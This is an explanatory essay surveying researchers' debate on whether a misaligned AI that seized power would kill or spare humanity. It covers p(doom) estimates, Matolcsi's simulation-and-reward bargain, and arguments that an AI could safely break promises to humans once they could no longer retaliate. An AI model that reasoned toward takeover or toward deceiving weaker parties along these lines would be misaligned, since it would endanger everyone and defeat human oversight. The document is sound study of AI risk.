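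Another commenter worried about an AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people, because it would have to look after whole ecosystems. Greenblatt thinks an AI would more naturally care most about what humans want, but that it could also protect them all at once by keeping its heaviest industry off the Earth. He estimates this would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. A three-year delay would lose it about half a billionth of the reachable universe, so a billionth of its concern would still be enough if it remembered to act on it.

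It is hard to say how strong a concern must be for an AI to reliably remember it, because that depends on how the AI directs its attention. A concern that made up a thousandth of what the AI cares about would be much harder to overlook. For a company with $100 billion a year, a thousandth would be $100 million, enough to give the task its own department.

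## Could outside parties supply the motive instead?

An AI that cares nothing for people might still keep them alive if outside parties gave it a reason to. After a takeover, humans would have little to offer the AI themselves, but others might reward it for sparing them or punish it for killing them. Since the AI would lose so little by sparing people, a very small reward or a very slight fear of punishment might be enough.

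A motive supplied by outside parties would be an instrumental reason to spare people, and some researchers count on it. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that an AI could have a small motive to keep humans alive either because it cares or because someone else compensates it.

### Selling people to aliens

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens who wanted some humans, out of pity or curiosity. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains and sell them. One commenter wondered why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a human zoo, then suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens and only one has to be interested. If one civilisation in ten would pay and the AI met fifteen, the chance of finding at least one buyer would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent, assuming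 their tastes were independent.

But a market for brain records wouldn't stop the AI from killing anyone. The records would take up almost no space, so the AI could scan people, ruin the Earth and keep the copies. It would have a reason to protect people only if the buyers insisted on living ones. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought buyers would need a very particular kind of kindness. They would have to mourn humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

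The AI might also have to wait a long time for its reward. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have taken the Earth. If they and the AI both spread at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by a millionth of 1 percent a year would value the reward at 60 percent of its full worth. At 0.001 percent a year, the reward would be worth practically nothing.

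Not every buyer would want what is good for humans. Soares expects many parties to bid for humans for their own reasons, and thinks anyone who survives this way should expect something weird rather than nice. Greenblatt mentions a worse possibility, in which someone pays the AI to harm people to threaten others who care about them.

### A good name among AIs

Shulman complained that Soares had left out an AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. An AI might spare its makers because killing them could make it look like a poor partner to the next AI it met.

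Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to doubt this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their book's supplement. A reputation for honesty is useful to people who expect to deal with one another again. But in a game of exactly ten rounds, a player can safely cheat in the tenth, because the other player has no eleventh round in which to retaliate. Concern for their reputation didn't stop European powers from breaking treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. An AI that had taken over would likewise face no later round in which humans could retaliate.

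An AI that cheats humans could still be perfectly reliable with its equals. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute designed a program called FairBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A more ruthless program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with partners that provably cooperate with it, but cheats some that would let it get away with cheating. Superintelligences might be able to inspect one another in this way, but humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to take part. Other superintelligences might therefore have no selfish reason to avoid an AI that cheats humans, just as a mechanic has no selfish reason to avoid a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

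A powerful AI that cared about humans could refuse to deal with an AI that killed them, just as a mechanic might avoid a man who had cheated her brother. Rival AIs that didn't care about humans might still compete to attract them if humans could flee from one to another, as in an economic model by Thompson (2025), but only while the AIs wanted what humans produced.

### Ten planets for one

The most detailed proposal, Matolcsi's, relies on humans in worlds where they kept control of AI. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. *Message to Any Future AI* similarly suggests leaving messages that make an AI suspect it is in a simulation designed to test its benevolence. Matolcsi's proposal also includes a reward for sparing humans.

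Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and together they settle a large part of the universe. They spend a little of their wealth simulating societies that are about to build AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool an AI that is barely clever enough to take over. If that is too hard, the simulators can use real planets with a fake sky.

When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. It has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite itself so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe; otherwise, it gets at most a server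 to run on.

An AI that had just taken over the real Earth would not know whether it was in one of these tests. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being simulated. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one if it isn't. An AI with a linear goal therefore spares them if

10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11

So an AI that wanted only paperclips would take the deal if it put the chance of being simulated above about 9 percent.

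However, the AI would lose much more than a planet by sparing people, since even a month's delay would put at least ten billion stars out of its reach. If each star had just one planet, the reward of ten planets would be a billionth of what the AI stood to lose. It would refuse unless it thought its world was at least a billion times more likely to be fake than real.

Matolcsi answers that humanity could offer more. He concedes that if aliens are advancing on the same galaxies, a year's delay might lose the AI as much as a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. But he thinks a successful humanity would give a ten-millionth of what it owned, because enough people would want to save their friends and families. That is ten times the loss, so the threshold would return to one in eleven if a single simulated AI received the full amount.

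Running more simulations would make the AI more confident that it was in one, but it would also divide the same reward among more AIs. For an AI with a linear goal, these effects cancel out. Soares therefore says that the simulations add nothing and that nobody is fooling anyone. That leaves a trade between worlds where humans won and worlds where they lost, called acausal because the parties never communicate and each acts on what it expects the other to do. Matolcsi agrees that his proposal is basically such a trade, but would still run the simulations, since an AI unmoved by such abstract reasoning might respond to the possibility that someone was testing it.

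### Can the winners afford it?

Let *q* be the share of civilisations like ours that keep control of their AI, and *X* the share of its resources that each of them spends on rewards. If the AI loses a share *c* by sparing people, the trade is worth it to the AI when

*qX* > (1 − *q*)*c*

For a month's delay (*c* ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹), and assuming that each successful civilisation can reach about as much of the universe as the AI could, the winners would have to pay at least this much:

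| Civilisations that succeed | Share of its resources each must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in a billion | 1.5 percent |

Soares, whose earlier essay on decision theory Matolcsi was answering, suspects that success could be far rarer than one in a billion. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success can't conclude that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches. Similarly, an engineer may be unsure whether a beam is thick enough, but if it is too thin, the bridge falls in practically every branch.

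Suppose humanity needs 75 coincidences to succeed, each with even odds. The branches where it succeeds then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 in 10²³. With some 10²¹ stars in reach, survivors who gave away everything they owned would be offering the equivalent of a fortieth of a star. They would need much better odds to offer enough for a month's delay, and even 36 coincidences would be slightly too many.

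Matolcsi thinks the odds are much higher. He also thinks the rescuers could come even from a civilisation that branched off 200 years ago, provided its people also once feared losing control of AI and made similar plans.

He and Greenblatt argued that Soares's own career counted against his argument. If Soares's work lowers the risk by just one in ten billion, and his birth could have depended on a single quantum coincidence, then one coincidence can change humanity's chances by far more than 3 in 10²³. This is a good argument against the figure of 75, but it does little to help Matolcsi's case. If only one civilisation in ten billion succeeded, each successful one would still have to give up 15 percent of everything it had in exchange for a month.

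Soares replied that 75 was roughly the point at which survivors could no longer buy a single star, not an estimate. He agreed that 75 coincidences fifty years ago could very likely have saved humanity, because different people would have been born. But he thinks that going further back makes the survivors more distant cousins, with many more lost populations to care about. They would also have to outbid other AIs, such as one that offered two planets' worth of paperclips in its own branch for one planet's worth of staples in this one.

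### Would they pay, and for mercy?

People who had survived might prefer to use their planets for something else. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make splitting resources between worlds a bad trade. Matolcsi answers that many people already think saving the Earth is worth several planets, and they could give these up from their own share. He finds it odd to warn parents that AI will kill their children while being unwilling to promise a billionth of the future to prevent it.

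Some commenters doubted that anyone could make such a promise today. One compared it to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich. Matolcsi replied that he was asking for something more like a hundred-millionth of the money, and that the adult would usually keep that promise. For a millionaire, that share would be one cent. The AI also wouldn't have to be certain that the simulators would keep their word. If it thought there was a 50 percent chance that they would, the threshold in the ten-planet version would rise only from one in eleven to one in six.

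Soares also sees no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans. They could be historians who reward nothing, or AIs that want something else. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a successful humanity would have at least as good a reason as anyone to simulate this moment in history. He published the proposal mainly so that a future AI could find it and treat it as evidence that some humans meant to carry out the plan.

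One commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, recreating its own youth over and over so that its younger self would think it safe to ignore humans. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, while the rewards take many. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI with a linear goal would never give up more than the Earth was worth to it.

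Matolcsi eventually proposed a bet, and Soares gave up one of his objections while they were working out the terms. He had argued that survivors would waste most of their payments on imaginary AIs, because they couldn't tell which doomed civilisations had really existed. He came to accept that survivors could wait until real aliens nearby were about to lose control of an AI, and test that AI.

But Soares thought this made the deception unnecessary. The rescuers could show themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give them another to live on, rather than hide and later give the AI two stars for leaving its makers one. He therefore thought the scheme amounted to a sale to local aliens. The prices may be equivalent, but the two arrangements could treat living people very differently. An AI expecting a sale might keep only copies of its makers, whereas one that thought it might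 be in Matolcsi's test would have to leave them unharmed from the start.

### How paid mercy differs from concern

An AI with a terminal concern for humans would keep that concern even after learning that nobody would reward it for sparing them. An AI motivated only by the reward might spare people while it thought the chance of being simulated was 20 percent, then kill them once its estimate fell to 5 percent. Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to bind itself early to sparing people, before it can find out whether it is being simulated. He admits that making such a change reliable may be hard, since the AI would basically have to solve the alignment problem for itself and its successors.

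Payment also depends on someone else's concern for humans. If hardly any minds care about weaker beings, few aliens will pay and few AIs will object to a massacre. This problem affects Matolcsi's plan less, because the plan requires only that some humans survive and remember being afraid.

An outside party offering a reward might, in one respect, protect people better than the AI's own faint kindness would. An AI that cared in its own peculiar way might edit people to suit its tastes, but one working for a reward would have to consider what the outside party wanted. Matolcsi says he would give ten planets for leaving humans alone and only two for keeping them as uploads. He would add up to ten more for improvements that the people on Earth didn't really object to. The AI wouldn't need to share his values, only to predict what he would reward, which its training taught it to do.

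Matolcsi would also subtract planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but he doesn't expect this to prevent much killing. An AI that killed half of humanity would lose five planets, which matters little compared with a better chance of controlling the universe. He thinks such an AI probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that his argument wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it win.

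## How likely do researchers think it is?

Nobody can run an experiment to measure how often AIs would spare people after taking over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to calculate the odds of AI wiping out humanity. People in the industry instead compare personal guesses, which they call p(doom). One reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research complained of never knowing how seriously to take such percentages. But they help people see where they disagree, especially when someone gives a number for each step, as Greenblatt did in September 2025.

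### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

All of Greenblatt's figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. By extinction he means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He doesn't count it as extinction if people knowingly choose to die out or to turn themselves into something else.

He starts with deaths from the AI's industrial expansion:

1. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from kindness or outside payment.
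2. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or racing a rival. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.
3. He gives a 30 percent chance that the motive is much stronger, making up more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. This lowers the 20 percent in the second step to about 15, so the chance of a sufficient motive rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 percent.

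In the other 28 percent of takeovers, expansion would kill a large share of humanity. Greenblatt lowers this to 25 percent, partly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. His 25 percent includes a 15 percent chance that expansion kills everyone.

If industry doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing them all. He adds an 8 percent chance of mass death and a 4 percent chance of extinction from AIs that actively want people to be dead or changed beyond recognition.

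The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, or roughly 25. If humanity avoids extinction, Greenblatt still expects about 35 percent of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51 percent.

### Which numbers matter most

Greenblatt gives 15 percent both to the AI having no motive to spare people and to expansion killing everyone. So a simple version of his estimate can assume that expansion causes extinction whenever the motive is missing, and never otherwise. If *m* is the chance that the AI has at least a small motive, the chance of extinction is

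1 − *m* × 0.95 × 0.96

where 0.95 and 0.96 are the chances that humanity survives the takeover itself and any hostility. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Inputs | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own | 22% |
| Small motive 50% likely, not 85% | 54% |
| Small motive 12.5% likely | 89% |
| Twice the risk of extinction from the takeover itself | 27% |
| Twice the risk of extinction from hostility | 26% |

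The chance that a small motive exists matters far more than any other factor, but the chance that it wouldn't be enough to spare people has more effect on the number of deaths. If the second chance were 40 percent instead of 15 percent, expansion would kill a large share of people in 49 percent of takeovers instead of 28 percent.

More than half of Greenblatt's 85 percent comes from outside payment, such as trade with aliens. He thinks there is only about a 50 percent chance that the AI would be slightly kind in the required sense. If kindness and payment are independent, the chance that payment supplies the motive must be 70 percent, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Someone who agreed with him about kindness but expected no payment should therefore put the chance of extinction at about 54 percent, more than twice his figure.

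In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50 percent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a one in three chance that it would kill everyone. He later edited the comment and lowered the first estimate to about 20 percent.

### What other people estimate

Other estimates often answer different questions. Some assume a takeover, while others assume only that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, has given numbers in online discussions. The philosopher William MacAskill gave some in a comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* There are also two small surveys. In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* collected answers on the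 Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on threats to humanity's future gave estimates.

| Who | Assuming | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A takeover | 25% chance of extinction |
| Christiano | A takeover | About 50% chance that billions die |
| Commenter on Greenblatt's notes | A takeover | 10–15% chance of any motive to spare people |
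| MacAskill | Humans lose power | Over 50%, perhaps 80% or more, that humanity survives past 2100 |
| Nesov | AGI arrives on the current path | 15–30% chance of extinction |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | AGI arrives | Median 15% chance of mass death |
| Summit attendees | Nothing | Median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |

Soares hasn't given a precise number for how sure he is that people would die, except that he might not go above 90 percent.

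The commenter assigns a 1 percent chance to the AI sparing people because of its own preferences, another 1 percent to payment from humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10 percent to dealings with aliens. These figures add up to slightly less than the commenter's total. The commenter's estimate for kindness is therefore about one-fiftieth of Greenblatt's. Even when an AI's goals include concern for humans, the commenter expects the AI almost always to satisfy that concern with crude simulated people who praise its work around the clock.

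These figures assume a takeover, so the overall risk is each figure multiplied by the chance of one. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 35 percent and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combining their estimates gives about a 9 percent chance that a takeover happens in that period and leads to extinction, and about a 17 percent chance that one happens and kills any particular person.

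The surveys are weak evidence about what experts think. Only 12 people answered the poll's question about mass death, and five to seven answered the later questions. The summit's organisers invited people who already worked on such risks, whose answers still ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

### Half of humanity, or all or nothing

An average of 50 percent dead could mean that half of humanity dies in every takeover, or that everyone dies in half of them. In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects a superintelligence to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. Levin also expects that people would fight desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and would either defeat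 the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them.

The comparison is loose, as Levin admits. Unlike a crashing plane, an AI could stop killing people once further killing gained it little. But Levin is right that societies can collapse suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold.

Levin calculates that a takeover would kill 89 percent of people on average, but this depends on what counts as a takeover. Levin puts the chance of extinction or near-extinction at 29 percent, the chance of a superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 percent of people at 8 percent, and the chance of fewer deaths than that at 63 percent. If the second outcome kills half of people on average, any one person has a 33 percent chance of dying. Dividing this by 37 percent, the combined chance of the first two outcomes, gives Levin's 89 percent,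 but only if none of the 63 percent involves a takeover. If AIs took over with almost no deaths in 20 of those 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 58 percent.

### Why the numbers differ so much

People disagree most about how likely kindness is before they consider any details. One critic of Greenblatt wouldn't expect an AI to reliably share any particular human value unless someone could explain exactly how the AI would develop it. Christiano, as Soares restates his argument, reasons that because humans are kind, we might start with a 50 percent chance that other minds are too. Learning how peculiar human history was might then lower Christiano's estimate to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

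The critic's rule is too strict, because nobody can explain exactly how today's models acquired most of their traits. But starting at 50 percent is arbitrary, because it would give the same answer whether or not the AI had learned from human writing.

Soares and Greenblatt also disagree about whether uploaded people count as dead. Soares counts uploads as deaths when he predicts that everyone will die, because he thinks most people would see them that way. Greenblatt makes an exception for people who would accept being uploaded on reflection, but says that counting every upload made without informed consent as a death would hardly change his numbers. Whether an AI scans people or shelters them, most of the delay comes from gathering them up, so an AI willing to scan them could almost as easily shelter them.

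Even if people consented to being uploaded, that might not count as sparing them. A commenter pointed out that an AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between a bare life in a shelter and a far richer one as an upload. Most might choose to be uploaded, but many of them would still see it as closer to death than to survival.

Definitions also matter when very few people survive. If the AI killed nearly everyone but kept a thousand people in a zoo, Greenblatt would say humanity had avoided extinction, while Levin puts that outcome in the same category as extinction.

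### Does the death toll change what anyone should do?

Greenblatt thinks even the difference between 25 and 90 percent of people dying shouldn't change many decisions, and Christiano says the risk of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

The number could matter more to someone who mainly wants to stay alive. Given Shlegeris's estimate of a 35 percent chance of a takeover, that person's risk of dying in one would be about 17 percent if takeovers killed half of humanity, and about 32 percent if they killed 90 percent. A seriously ill person who hoped AI would find a cure might accept the first risk and refuse the second. Most people would probably refuse both. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, the median answer among the few people who answered the question was that even a 1 percent chance of doom was too high to justify building AGI.

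The number also matters for honesty. Predictions of certain death could help Soares win support, so Shulman wanted him to check them as carefully as claims that didn't help his cause.

Soares denies that he tries to persuade people that catastrophe is nearly certain. He says that in a half-hour talk to newcomers, he usually aims to convince them only that the chance of an existential catastrophe within twenty years is above 5 percent. He considered adding footnotes to say that an AI or aliens might one day run copies of the dead. In his reply to Greenblatt's notes, he was happy to acknowledge this possibility but thought it too exotic to mention when explaining the basic danger. Leaving out copies in an alien zoo is reasonable, but it is less reasonable to leave out the possibility that people stay alive in their own bodies, which Greenblatt expects in most takeovers.

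Hutchinson observes that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, now pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction. MacAskill argues that AI would spread to the stars whether or not it disempowered humans, so AI safety affects who guides the future rather than whether there is one. On this view, a human dictator who used AI to seize permanent power would be a similar threat. MacAskill thinks this threat gets too little money and work compared with misaligned AI.

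### Surviving without power

Nesov thinks many people make the opposite mistake of treating survival as a victory. Nesov gives extinction a 15 to 30 percent chance and expects permanent disempowerment in about 90 percent of the remaining futures. That leaves a 7 to 9 percent chance that humans keep a large share of the universe. In another discussion, Nesov put extinction at 20 percent and humans keeping a large share at 2 percent. Nesov's p(doom) would then be 20 percent if doom means extinction and 98 percent if it means losing nearly everything humanity could have had.

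Most people seem to use the narrower meaning. About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered the poll's question about definitions did not count disempowerment as doom. The person who ran the poll did, and put the chance of mass death at 15 percent and of disempowerment without mass death at 60 percent, which makes their p(doom) either 15 or 75 percent, depending on the definition.

One reader doubted that disempowerment was so likely, because the AI would have to be kind enough to spare people but not kind enough to share power with them. However, a wide range of concern for humans fits that description. If the AI has a linear goal, preserving the Earth requires at most about a billionth of its concern to be for humans, while giving them a tenth of the universe requires about a tenth. The second level is at least about a hundred million times the first, so an AI could care far more about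 people than it needed to spare them and still leave them with almost nothing.

Nesov points out that a given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people who wanted to become as capable as the ruling AIs never could. Long after the stars had burned out, a civilisation with few resources would also have to shrink or end sooner than one with many. Nesov suspects that people accept this future because it resembles ordinary life, in which nobody lives to see the distant future, but it might look different to someone who could live for trillions of years.

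Other people doubt that such distant losses should count as a catastrophe. One commenter said hardly anyone worries about humanity's far-off potential, and that calling its loss an "existential" risk misuses a word most people associate with ceasing to exist.

For Nesov, the difference affects how long humanity should wait before building AGI. If waiting a thousand years would let humans keep most of the universe, Nesov thinks they should wait, since the delay would lose only a tiny part of it. Other disasters could happen during the pause, but humans would cause nearly all the serious ones, and a world able to enforce such a long pause could probably prevent those too. But everyone alive today would probably die before the pause ended, including many whom a slightly kind AI might have kept alive.
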